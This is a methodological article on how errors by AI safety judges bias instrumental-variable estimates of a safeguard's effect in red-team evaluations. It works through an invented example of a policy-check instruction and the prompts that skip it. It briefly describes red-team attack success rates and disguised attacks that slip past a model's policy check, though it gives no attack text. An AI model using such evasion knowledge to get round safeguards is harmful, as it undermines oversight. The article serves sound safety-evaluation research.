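# Which way judge errors bias instrumental-variable estimates of AI safety interventions

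## Background: a randomised safety test scored by an AI judge

Instrumental-variable estimation measures the effect of a treatment when researchers can randomise the offer of the treatment but cannot control who takes it. The method comes from economics and medical statistics, but tests of AI systems often have the same structure. A developer may want to know how much a safety measure (the *safeguard*) reduces harmful output from a large language model (LLM). The developer can assign the safeguard to a random half of the test cases, but it may fail to operate in some of them and may operate in some of the others. Nobody reads most of the responses. Instead, a second AI model labels each one harmful or harmless, and its errors affect the estimate of the safeguard's effect.

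### Red-team evaluations and attack success rates

The usual setting is a red-team evaluation, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes how testers assemble a set of adversarial prompts, score the model's responses for harmfulness, and compare the outcome with an earlier version of the model or with a fixed threshold. Models can also write the prompts. For one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity harms, and OpenAI reported the share of these attacks that GPT-6 Astra refused.

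Developers also use such tests to see what a safeguard does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for harmful requests with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before a conversation. Without one, 94.67% of responses did not facilitate the harm. On Anthropic's consumer website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. This comparison of two product configurations did not randomly assign individual cases, but it addresses the same question of how much harm the safeguard prevents.

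The standard summary of a red-team evaluation is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that the scorer, human or AI, judged to have produced a harmful response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the name covers different quantities. Some studies collect one response per prompt, while others collect hundreds and count a success if any of them is harmful, which makes success much more likely. A prompt that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. Everything below assumes one response per prompt, so the attack success rate is the proportion of responses labelled "harmful".

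### Why an LLM does the scoring

Safety tests use AI judges mainly because human evaluation is "prohibitively expensive" at the scale of modern red teaming, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges. The audit's team labelled 2,370 responses and used a labelling service for 4,272 more. They still had to limit the work to responses that an automatic judge had already flagged, because one attack method makes up to 10,000 attempts at a single request.

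Searching responses for fixed strings of text is cheaper than using an LLM judge, but it works badly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a program that did this labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. An LLM judge did far better on the same material. On 185 responses, its labels for unsafe compliance agreed closely with those of a human annotator who had not seen the judge's labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Testers can also change what an LLM judge counts as harmful by rewriting its instructions, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) attributes the popularity of LLM judges to this flexibility. Here, the word *judge* also covers smaller classifiers trained specifically for safety, such as Llama Guard, which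 do the same job.

### Truth, verdict and the two kinds of error

A judge's errors are defined relative to a correct label. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion that defines success from the judge that stands in for it. The criterion is what a careful expert would decide when applying the stated policy, and testers normally have no direct access to it. Below, Y = 1 means that a response is harmful under the criterion, and Y′ = 1 means that the judge labels it harmful.

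Deciding which responses count as harmful requires judgement. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. Level 3 includes partial help with heavy caveats. Malicious code that would not run could still count, because the labellers assessed whether the model complied, not how competently it did so. Anthropic describes its grading as "deliberately conservative". In one scenario, the model declined to give the injection dose the user had asked for but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even though they discouraged use.

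Whether such a flag is an error depends on the criterion. The label is right if the criterion forbids any procedural detail, but arguably a false alarm if it asks whether the response made harm more likely. A judge's accuracy therefore has no meaning until someone writes the criterion down. Kaur similarly notes that a stricter scoring rule raises the measured harm rate even when the model hasn't changed. OpenAI warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, partly because the graders have changed.

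Once the criterion is fixed, a judge can still miss harmful responses or flag harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. The table uses the values from the running example below.

| | Judge's label: harmful (Y′ = 1) | Judge's label: harmless (Y′ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful response (Y = 1)** | 0.90 (sensitivity) | 0.10 (missed harm) |
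| **Harmless response (Y = 0)** | 0.20 (false alarm) | 0.80 (specificity) |

Each row adds up to 1, because each row describes what happens to responses of one true kind. *Youden's index* combines the two numbers:

$$r_Y = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

For this judge it is 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that ignores the response and labels at random scores 0. A negative value means the labels are so systematically wrong that reversing them would help.

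Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is a poor way to compare judges because it mostly reflects how common harm is in the test set. So does precision, the share of "harmful" labels that are correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from work on policy violations, with a test set in which 8.3% of responses were violations. One judge had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and another had 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge had the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), although it missed far more violations and had a lower Youden's index (0.49 against 0.61). A program that labelled every response harmless would have a higher accuracy than either judge, at about 0.92, but an index of zero.

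Sensitivity and specificity do not have this defect, because each is calculated from either truly harmful responses or truly harmless ones, never a mix. That is a reason to base the analysis on them, but they can still vary. A judge can miss some kinds of harmful response more often than others, so if a safeguard changes the kind of response a model gives, the judge's error rates may change too.

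### The running example

One invented test will serve throughout. None of its numbers comes from a real system.

A developer has a large set of red-team prompts. For each prompt, a coin toss decides whether to add an instruction telling the model to run a policy check before answering. In this check, the model compares the request with a written list of what it may not help with. The coin toss is the *assignment*, Z. Prompts with the instruction form the safeguard arm (Z = 1), and prompts without it form the control arm (Z = 0). The *uptake*, D, is whether the model actually runs the check. The model runs it in 90% of cases in the safeguard arm and, without being told to, in 10% of cases in the control arm.

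The true harm rate is 0.24 in the safeguard arm and 0.40 in the control arm, so assignment lowers harm by 0.16. The developer never sees these figures. What the developer sees are the labels of a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80 in both arms. With 1,000 cases in each arm and no luck of the draw, the labels come out like this:

| Per 1,000 cases | Safeguard arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
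| Harmful responses | 240 | 400 |
| Harmful, and labelled harmful | 216 | 360 |
| Harmless, but labelled harmful | 152 | 120 |
| All responses labelled harmful | 368 | 480 |

The judged harm rates are 0.368 in the safeguard arm and 0.48 in the control arm, which are too high by 0.128 and 0.08 respectively. The gap between them is 0.112, smaller than the true gap of 0.16. A developer who trusted the labels would overestimate how dangerous the model is and underestimate how much the safeguard helps.

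The third row of the table partly explains how both can happen at once. Only harmless responses can produce false alarms, and the safeguard arm has more of them (760 against 600) because the safeguard works, so it also has more false alarms. The judge misses more harmful responses in the control arm (40 against 24), which narrows the gap further.

### When a judge overstates a harm rate

The overstatement in each arm follows from a short formula. Write *p* for the true harm rate and *p′* for the judged one. The judge labels as harmful a share of the truly harmful responses and a smaller share of the harmless ones:

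$$p' = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the bias as false alarms minus missed harm:

$$p' - p = (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p) - (1 - \text{sensitivity})\,p$$

In the safeguard arm that is 0.152 − 0.024 = 0.128. When harm is rare, there are many harmless responses to raise false alarms and few harmful ones to miss, so the first term wins and the judge overstates the rate. When harm is common, the second term wins. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two cancel. They write about the share of correct answers, but the algebra is the same for the share of harmful ones:

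$$p^{*} = \frac{1 - \text{specificity}}{2 - \text{sensitivity} - \text{specificity}}$$

For the judge in the example, this threshold is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. The judge overstates any true harm rate below 0.67 and understates any rate above it. The true rates in both arms of the example are well below the threshold. If the true rate were 0.80, the judge would report 0.76.

The problem gets worse as models get safer. Applied to a model whose true harm rate is 1%, the example judge would report about 21%, nearly all of it false alarms. Real graders need to be much more specific than that to be of any use on current models. Without a system prompt, 5.33% of Claude Fable 5.1's responses failed Anthropic's test. A grader with a specificity of 0.95 could produce a figure of about that size from a model that did no harm at all. (The 0.47% that Anthropic measured with the system prompt makes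 a false-alarm rate that high implausible, at least for those responses.)

Whether overstatement occurs also depends on which kind of error a judge tends to make. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with human majority labels on the same 596 model outputs. One was a classifier trained for the purpose, and the other three were small general-purpose LLMs, much weaker than the best current models. Each judge's specificity follows from its published precision, recall (also called sensitivity) and accuracy. The last two columns below apply each judge's error rates to the true harm rates of the running example.

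| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity (approx.) | Judged rate when truth is 0.24 | Judged rate when truth is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The invented judge is quite close to the trained classifier. Phi-3.5-mini has a threshold of about 0.26, so its judged harm rate is nearly right for the safeguard arm but too low for the control arm. The two Qwen models miss most of the harm and would make either arm look fairly safe. The same responses could produce a judged harm rate of 36% or 2%, depending on the judge. In this example, all five judges show a smaller gap between the arms than the true 0.16.

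Judge errors made the safeguard look weaker than it is in that calculation, which assumed that each judge errs equally often in both arms. They may not always do so, because a model that has just run a policy check may well write in a way that changes how often a judge errs. The developer also wants to know the effect of the check itself, not of the instruction to run it. The Wald estimate of that effect divides the gap in harm rates by the gap in uptake, and the record of uptake can also contain mistakes. Which way is the estimated effect of the safeguard wrong, and when can a tester know?

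## The Wald estimate: from random assignment to the effect of the safeguard

Suppose for now that the developer's records are perfect, with a true label for every response and a correct note of whether the model ran the policy check. Comparing the cases where the model ran the check with the cases where it did not would still give the wrong estimate of the check's effect, even with more cases.

### Why comparing by actual uptake misleads

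The coin toss decides which prompts carry the instruction, but the prompt itself has a say in whether the model follows it. In the running example, the prompts are of three types, whose names come from trials in which patients do or do not take a drug:

| Type | Share of prompts | Check run in control arm? | Check run in safeguard arm? | Harm rate, control arm | Harm rate, safeguard arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
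| Always-takers | 10% | Yes | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Never-takers | 10% | No | No | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Compliers | 80% | No | Yes | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The always-takers might be requests so plainly dangerous that the model consults its policy unprompted and nearly always refuses. The never-takers might be well-disguised attacks, where the disguise both keeps the model from consulting its policy and leads it to give a harmful answer.

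In the safeguard arm, the checked cases are the always-takers and the compliers, with a combined harm rate of (0.01 + 0.16) / 0.90, or 0.19. The unchecked cases are all never-takers, with a harm rate of 0.70. The difference is −0.51, although the check lowers harm by only 0.20 among compliers. The other 0.31 arises because the disguised attacks were more dangerous to begin with.

Pooling the two arms makes the error smaller but does not remove it. With half the prompts in each arm, the harm rate is 0.18 in checked cases and 0.46 in unchecked ones, a difference of −0.28. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, call this an *as-treated* analysis and derive what it adds to the complier effect. One extra term compares always-takers with compliers when both have the treatment, and the other compares never-takers with compliers when both go without:

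$$-0.28 = -0.20 + \frac{0.10}{0.50}(0.10 - 0.20) - \frac{0.10}{0.50}(0.70 - 0.40)$$

A developer might instead drop every case where the model did not do what the coin toss assigned. This *per-protocol* analysis gives 0.19 − 0.43 = −0.24, but Athey and Imbens advise against it.

All of these errors make the safeguard look more effective than it is, but only because the model in the example skips the check on its most dangerous prompts. If a model instead ran the check mainly on requests that already looked dangerous, the checked cases could have more harm than the unchecked ones, making a useful check look harmful.

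### Deriving the estimate

The coin toss does make the two arms comparable. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) sets out how to get from a comparison of the arms to the effect of a treatment that some participants do not take. The argument requires four assumptions.

*Random assignment* means that the three types make up the same share of each arm, apart from chance. *Monotonicity* means that there is no fourth type, the *defiers*, for which the model would run the check only if nobody asked it to. Write π for a type's share of the prompts and *h* for its harm rate, with subscripts a, n and c for always-takers, never-takers and compliers. The harm rates in the two arms are then

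$$E[Y \mid Z=1] = \pi_a h_a + \pi_n h_n + \pi_c h_c(1) = 0.01 + 0.07 + 0.16 = 0.24$$

$$E[Y \mid Z=0] = \pi_a h_a + \pi_n h_n + \pi_c h_c(0) = 0.01 + 0.07 + 0.32 = 0.40$$

where *h*<sub>c</sub>(1) is the compliers' harm rate with the check and *h*<sub>c</sub>(0) their rate without it. The always-takers and never-takers contribute the same amounts to both lines because of the *exclusion restriction*: assignment affects harm only by changing whether the model runs the check. Where it doesn't change that, it changes nothing. Subtracting the second line from the first removes both groups:

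$$E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0] = \pi_c\,[h_c(1) - h_c(0)] = -0.16$$

This is the assignment effect. It equals the complier effect diluted by the 20% of prompts on which the instruction makes no difference to uptake. To undo the dilution, the developer needs the share of compliers, which the uptake rates supply. In the safeguard arm, the model runs the check for always-takers and compliers (0.90), and in the control arm for always-takers only (0.10). The difference, 0.80, is the first stage. As long as it is *not zero*, which is the fourth assumption, the developer can divide by it:

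$$\text{Wald estimate} = \frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[D \mid Z=1] - E[D \mid Z=0]} = \frac{-0.16}{0.80} = -0.20$$

The developer never has to know which prompt is of which type. Four averages are enough.

Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this quantity the *local average treatment effect*, "local" because it describes only those whose treatment the instrument changes. The same records also give the two harm rates behind the difference, using a method of the economist Alberto Abadie that Goldsmith-Pinkham (2023) presents in *Canonical Research Designs IV*. The share of all cases that are both checked and harmful is 0.17 in the safeguard arm and 0.01 in the control arm, so the compliers' harm rate with the check is (0.17 − 0.01) / 0.80 = 0.20. The share that are unchecked and harmful is 0.39 in the control arm and 0.07 in the safeguard arm, so their harm rate without the check is (0.39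 − 0.07) / 0.80 = 0.40. The developer can therefore report that the check halves harm among compliers, which is more informative than the difference alone.

### What counts as uptake

When a model may ignore an instruction, uptake is whether it did what the instruction asked. Someone has to define what counts as doing so, because a model asked to compare a request with its policy can mention the policy without making the comparison.

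People can decline some safeguards, such as a stricter content setting that users can switch off. Trials of AI tools at work face the same problem. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service that gave randomly chosen staff access to an AI assistant. Access did not guarantee use, so the analysis took access as the instrument and the rate of actual use as the treatment. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) tested a system in Sierra Leone that recommends how to allocate medicines but lets officials override it (*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*). They measured uptake as the overlap between recommended and actual allocations, which ranged from 0.89 to 1. The people who decline a safety setting may well be those looking for harmful material, which would make it especially unreliable to compare people who keep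 the setting on with those who switch it off.

Suppose the coin toss decides whether a response filter is on, and uptake means that the filter fires and replaces the response with a refusal. The filter cannot fire in the control arm, so there are no always-takers and no defiers. Monotonicity therefore holds by design, as *Profiling Compliers in Instrumental Variables Designs* (2021) points out for any treatment that the control group cannot get. The compliers are the cases that would trigger the filter. Since a refusal is harmless, the complier effect is minus the harm rate those cases would have had without the filter. If 30% of the blocked responses would have been harmful, the Wald estimate is −0.30, whatever share of the total harm the filter catches. A filter that blocked only a few blatantly harmful responses and missed all other harm would score −1. The assignment effect is therefore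 usually more useful for filters.

### Testing the assumptions on AI systems

Random assignment is the easiest of the four to secure because the developer controls it. But if responses that include a check time out more often and the developer drops them, the remaining cases in the two arms are no longer comparable. An automated attacker that learns from one case to the next causes a different problem, because the outcome of one case then depends on what happened in another. Athey and Imbens describe assigning whole clusters of units to an arm when the units within a cluster affect each other. Here that would mean giving each attacker prompts from only one arm.

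Monotonicity is plausible when assignment simply encourages the treatment, although Goldsmith-Pinkham notes that heavy-handed encouragement can backfire. Athey and Imbens contrast such assignment with studies that use the random allocation of criminal cases to judges, where a judge who is stricter on average need not be stricter with every defendant. A test that compares two safety prompts, each of which sometimes sets off a check, looks more like the judge studies.

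A few defiers bias the estimate only slightly, though. Suppose 5% of the prompts were defiers and 85% were compliers, so the first stage is 0.80. If the check lowered harm by 0.60 among the defiers, three times its effect among the compliers, the Wald estimate would be (−0.17 + 0.03) / 0.80, or about −0.18, instead of the compliers' −0.20.

Because language models sample their words, a prompt may not have a fixed type. The same prompt with the same instruction may lead to a check on one run and not on the next, so a prompt has only a probability of being checked in each arm. *Nonparametric identification and efficient estimation of causal effects with instrumental variables* (2024) traces how criticism of monotonicity led statisticians to a *stochastic* version of it. For an AI test, the natural version is that the instruction does not lower the probability of a check on any prompt. Suppose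 also that, for a given prompt, the randomness that decides whether the check runs is unrelated to harm except through the check. The Wald estimate is then a weighted average of the effects on individual prompts, with each prompt weighted by the rise in its probability of a check. A prompt that goes from 0.10 to 0.90 counts eight times as much as one that goes from 0.40 to 0.50. The assumption about randomness is questionable, because a response that happens to open cautiously may be both more likely to include a check and less likely to end in harm.

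Exclusion is the assumption most likely to fail, and randomisation does not guarantee it. The standard example is the US draft lottery during the Vietnam War, which economists have used to study the effects of military service. Although the draw was random, *Labour by Design* (2022) notes that some men with unlucky numbers may have left the country to avoid the draft, which could have affected their later earnings even though they never served. An instruction to check a policy can violate exclusion in the same way, because it also signals that policy matters, and the model may answer more guardedly even when it runs no check.

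Suppose the instruction lowers harm among the never-takers from 0.70 to 0.50 in this way. The safeguard arm's harm rate falls to 0.22, the assignment effect becomes −0.18 and the Wald estimate −0.225. The check gets the credit for something the wording did. Goldsmith-Pinkham gives the formula of Angrist and colleagues for this bias:

$$\text{bias} = (\text{direct effect among non-compliers}) \times \frac{\text{share of non-compliers}}{\text{share of compliers}}$$

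In the example, the direct effect averages −0.10 over never-takers and always-takers together, so the bias is −0.10 × 0.20 / 0.80 = −0.025. If the instruction instead lowered harm by a flat 0.05 in every case, checked or not, the bias would be −0.05 divided by the share of compliers. Even a small side effect of an instruction is therefore a serious problem when uptake is low. The bias would be −0.06 with 80% compliers, but −0.25 with 20%, which is larger than the true effect of the check.

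Always-takers can break the exclusion restriction too, if the model checks more thoroughly when instructed than when unprompted. More generally, a system prompt rarely changes only one thing. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) discusses experiments that assign people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. An uncivil conversation may also be longer or more emotionally intense, so a difference in outcomes need not come from the incivility. Similarly, if a safety prompt shortens answers as well as prompting a check, a difference in outcomes need not come from the check.

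The data can sometimes show that the assumptions fail. If the assumptions hold, the share of cases that are both checked and harmful cannot be lower in the safeguard arm than in the control arm, and neither can the share that are checked and harmless. For unchecked cases, neither share can be higher in the safeguard arm. Jiang and Ding (2020), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, tested one of these conditions on a well-known experiment in which randomly chosen doctors received letters encouraging flu vaccination, and rejected it with a p-value below one in a billion. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. In the running example, the unchecked and harmful share is 0.39 in the control arm and 0.07 in the safeguard arm. The guarded answers just described would lower the safeguard arm's share to 0.05, and the example would still pass easily.

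The design of the experiment offers a better defence. The developer could give the control arm a text of similar length and tone that mentions the policy but doesn't ask for a check, so that any general increase in caution affects both arms. Software around the model could also force the check to run, which would eliminate the never-takers. Alternatively, the developer can treat the instruction itself as the safeguard. This answers a more modest question, but it doesn't need the exclusion assumption, and the answer is the assignment effect, −0.16.

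The size of the first stage can at least be estimated from the data. With 1,000 cases per arm and a first stage of 0.80, the standard error of the Wald estimate is about 0.025. If the instruction raised uptake only from 0.10 to 0.12, dividing by 0.02 would multiply the random error in the assignment effect by 50. The standard error would then be about 1.1, on a scale where no effect can be larger than 1.

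### Who the compliers are

Nobody can pick out the compliers in a single run of the test, because a checked case in the safeguard arm may be a complier or an always-taker. But the developer can still describe them as a group. Goldsmith-Pinkham shows that a category's share among compliers is its share of the whole sample, multiplied by the category's own first stage and divided by the overall one. If cybersecurity prompts make up 30% of the test set and have a first stage of 0.60, compared with 0.80 overall, they are 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.80 = 22.5% of the compliers. Testers of AI systems can also run the same prompt many times in both arms to estimate how much the instruction changes uptake on each prompt, which a drug trial cannot do with a patient.

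When the unit is a whole transcript, its type depends on the person as well as the opening prompt. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned the uncivil chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll escalates it, so the same assignment leads to very different conversations. Similarly, two red teams could find different complier effects for the same model and instruction.

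Critics call the complier effect too narrow to be useful, and the objection has some force in safety testing. The never-takers in the example are the most dangerous prompts in the set, and the estimate of −0.20 does not describe them. Their harm rate without a check is 0.70, and there are no data on their harm rate with one, so the effect could be anything from −0.70 to +0.30. For always-takers, by the same reasoning, it lies between −0.90 and +0.10. Combining the three groups, as Athey and Imbens do, puts the average effect of the check over all prompts between −0.32 and −0.12. The check therefore reduces harm on average, but a developer who expects the next model to follow the instruction every time cannot assume that the check will lower the harm rate by 0.20 on the prompts where the current model ignores the instruction.

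The prompt also affects the effective sample size, because a prompt that elicits one harmful response will probably elicit another. Suppose a developer collects 50 responses to each of 200 prompts. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5 and every response to a prompt is in the same arm, the 10,000 responses carry about as much information as 390 independent ones. Athey and Imbens recommend averaging within each cluster and analysing the averages, which here means one harm rate per prompt.

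If the developer instead tosses the coin separately for each response, ordinary standard errors are enough for conclusions about those 200 prompts, but conclusions about attacks in general still have to allow for the clustering of responses by prompt. Near-copies of a prompt raise the same problem, even with one response per prompt.

### How common the method is in AI evaluation

Instrumental variables seem to be rare in tests of AI models. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) surveys where causal inference could help developers, from training data to safety audits, and argues that the field underuses it. The survey mentions one instrumental-variable method, which removes confounding from the data used to align models with human preferences, but does not discuss it for evaluation or safety audits. Because the survey sets out a research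 agenda and does not count studies, it cannot show how often instrumental variables are used. The trials in Alibaba's customer service and Sierra Leone's medicine supply use randomised access to AI, but they study what happens when people use a tool, not whether a model's responses are harmful.

Part of the reason may be that many safety comparisons have full uptake. When a developer compares two versions of a model, all cases in one arm and none in the other get the new version. The first stage is then one, and the Wald estimate is the difference in harm rates. A trial of AI in university teaching came close to full uptake. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), two instructors in the treatment group never introduced the AI they had proposed. The ordinary regression left out their classes, while the instrumental-variable regression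 kept them. Without those two instructors, the regressions would have been equivalent. An error in the harm labels affects only the numerator of the Wald estimate, so what follows about such errors also applies to a plain comparison of attack success rates between two arms.

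## Judge errors that are equally common in both arms

In the running example, the judge's labels now replace the true harm labels. The judge has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80 in both arms. Uptake is still recorded perfectly, so the first stage stays at 0.80 and any bias in the Wald estimate comes from its numerator.

### Why the estimate shrinks

Collecting the terms in *p* turns the earlier formula for the judged harm rate into a straight line, the form that Lee and colleagues use for LLM judges:

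$$p' = r_Y\,p + (1 - \text{specificity})$$

The last term is 0.20 in both arms, so it disappears when the developer subtracts one judged rate from the other. Writing 1 for the safeguard arm and 0 for the control arm,

$$p'_1 - p'_0 = r_Y\,(p_1 - p_0) = 0.70 \times (-0.16) = -0.112$$

Dividing by the first stage gives the Wald estimate:

$$\frac{-0.112}{0.80} = -0.14 = r_Y \times (-0.20)$$

The judge's errors shrink, or *attenuate*, the estimated complier effect by 30%. When the safeguard turns a harmful response into a harmless one, the chance that the judge labels it harmful falls from 0.90 to 0.20. Each prevented harm therefore lowers the expected number of "harmful" labels by 0.70, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

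Jiang and Ding prove the general result as their Theorem 1. If τ<sub>c</sub> is the complier effect and τ′<sub>c</sub> is what the Wald estimate converges to when the records contain errors, then

$$\tau_c = \tau'_c \times \frac{r_D}{r_Y}$$

When the record of uptake is perfect, r<sub>D</sub> is 1 and the estimate converges to r<sub>Y</sub> times the complier effect. The theorem requires the assumptions of the previous section, a positive r<sub>Y</sub>, and judge errors that depend only on the true outcome.

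The idea is much older than LLM judges. In *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), Bross observed that the standard tests for comparing two groups assume correct classification, and asked how wrong labels affect their conclusions. Doctors rarely misclassify deaths, but when a disease is hard to diagnose, they may miss real cases or mistake another disease for it. Jiang and Ding credit Bross with showing that such errors in the outcome shrink the estimated difference between groups. In 1968, Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, multiplied the true difference between two disease rates by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which equals Youden's index. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, and Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derive the same factor for LLM judges that compare two versions of an AI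 product.

### What the errors leave intact

If the safeguard has no effect and the judge's error rates are equal in both arms, the true harm rates are equal, so the judged rates are equal too. The expected estimate is then zero however poor the judge is, and a significance test at the 5% level still gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the safeguard does have an effect, a poor judge can hide it.

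The expected estimate also has the right sign whenever r<sub>Y</sub> is positive. Gullen and colleagues point out that this is certain if each kind of error occurs less than half the time, though this condition is stricter than necessary. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small judges compared earlier, misses most of the harm but still has an index of about 0.16, so it would shrink the effect from −0.20 to about −0.03 without reversing it. A negative index probably points to a software fault. If a script swapped the judge's two labels, the index in the example would become −0.70 and the estimate +0.14, so a useful check would look harmful.

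Relative comparisons between safeguards also remain accurate. Schultzberg notes that when the index is the same for all the changes being compared, the judge rescales every effect by the same factor. A safeguard that is twice as effective as another will still look twice as effective, even if both look weaker than they are.

Judge errors that are equally common in both arms also can't explain a failed test of the instrumental-variable assumptions. Jiang and Ding prove that the inequalities described in the previous section must still hold when the judge's labels replace the true outcomes. Such errors in the outcome therefore could not explain the violation they found in the flu vaccination experiment.

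A larger test reduces the random error but not the bias, because the factor of 0.70 stays the same. With 1,000 cases per arm, an ordinary 95% confidence interval based on the judge's labels would contain the true effect of −0.20 in about 40% of tests. With 2,000 cases per arm it would do so in about 12%, and with 10,000 almost never, because the interval narrows around −0.14. Lee and colleagues ran simulations of a single success rate, using 1,000 cases and a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70. The ordinary interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

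### Noise in a score and errors in a verdict

Statistics courses often teach that random measurement error in an outcome makes an estimate noisier but does not bias it, a rule that concerns continuous outcomes. Jiang and Ding note that an error added to the true outcome does not bias the Wald estimate if it is unrelated to that outcome and averages zero. Suppose the judge rated the severity of each response, and its errors averaged zero at every true level of severity. The errors would average out within each arm, and the developer would get the right difference in mean severity.

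A yes-or-no verdict cannot have errors like that, because the judge can only err by labeling a harmful response (Y = 1) as 0 or a harmless one as 1. The example judge's average error is −0.10 on harmful responses and +0.20 on harmless ones. These errors shrink the gap between the two groups' average labels by 0.30, which is why the index is 0.70 instead of 1.

Rating scales have a milder version of the same problem because they have end points. On a scale from 1 to 5, any error on a response that deserves a 1 must be upward. If a developer applies a cut-off to an unbiased score to get an attack success rate, the resulting verdict on each response can again be wrong in only one direction.

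### Differences and ratios

Developers may prefer to report a safeguard's effect as a percentage reduction in harm. In the running example, assignment to the safeguard lowers the true harm rate from 0.40 to 0.24, a reduction of 40%. The judge's labels show a fall from 0.48 to 0.368, which is only 23%. The false-alarm rate cancels in a difference but not in a ratio:

$$\frac{p'_1}{p'_0} = \frac{r_Y\,p_1 + (1 - \text{specificity})}{r_Y\,p_0 + (1 - \text{specificity})}$$

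The same thing happens among compliers. The check halves their true harm rate, but the rate measured with the judge's labels falls by only 29%, from 0.48 to 0.34.

If the judge produces no false positives, however, the second term is zero in both the numerator and the denominator. The index then equals the sensitivity, which cancels, and the ratio is unbiased. *Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown* (2021) calls this a well-known result in epidemiology. Martin's *Example of Misclassification Bias* illustrates it with a test that misses 30% of cases in both groups but has perfect specificity, which leaves a true risk ratio of 2 unchanged. In the running example, a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and perfect specificity would give harm rates of 0.36 and 0.216, and so the correct 40% reduction. The difference between the rates would still be too small, and the Wald estimate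 would be −0.18.

Martin advises choosing a cut-off with very high specificity when the goal is to estimate a ratio. A developer could also have people review every response that the judge flags and count only the harm they confirm. The vaccine paper describes a similar proposal by Lawrence and Greenwald for removing false positives from a comparison of disease rates. Either approach works only if the judge misses the same proportion of harmful responses in both arms.

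False alarms distort the risk ratio most when harm is rare. Martin illustrates this with calculations that Copeland and colleagues published in 1977. With true disease rates of 5% and 2.5% and a sensitivity of 0.90, lowering the specificity from 1 to 0.95 reduces the ratio from 2 to about 1.3. The distortion can be even larger for current AI models. If a safeguard halved harm from 1% to 0.5%, the example judge would report rates of 20.7% and 20.35%, a reduction of less than 2%. The difference between the two rates would still shrink by only the usual 30%, from 0.5 to 0.35 percentage points.

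### How many more cases the developer needs

Judge errors make a real effect harder to detect. The usual test statistic, *z*, is the size of the assignment effect divided by its standard error. With 2,000 cases per arm, true labels would give *z* = 0.16 / 0.0145, or about 11.0, while the judge's labels give 0.112 / 0.0155, or about 7.2. Because *z* grows with the square root of the number of cases, the developer needs about (11.0 / 7.2)², or 2.3, times as many cases to reach the same *z* with the judge's labels as with true labels.

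Most of the increase in the required number of cases comes from the shrinkage, which alone multiplies that number by 1 / 0.70², or 2.04. The remaining factor of 1.14 arises because false alarms push both judged rates closer to one half, where a proportion varies most from sample to sample. The effect in the example is large enough to detect easily anyway, but if the safeguard lowered harm from 2% to 1%, the same judge would raise the required number of cases 23-fold.

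Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records to Measure Goals-of-Care*, calculated this loss of power for a randomised trial with 2,512 hospital patients. The outcome was whether clinicians had documented a conversation about the goals of a patient's care, which a language model could identify from the notes. With perfect labels, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With the model's labels (sensitivity 0.825, specificity 0.892), the difference would have to be 7.6 points for the same chance of detection. The researchers calculated that figure by putting the misclassified proportions into the standard power formula, and simulated trials agreed closely with the results.

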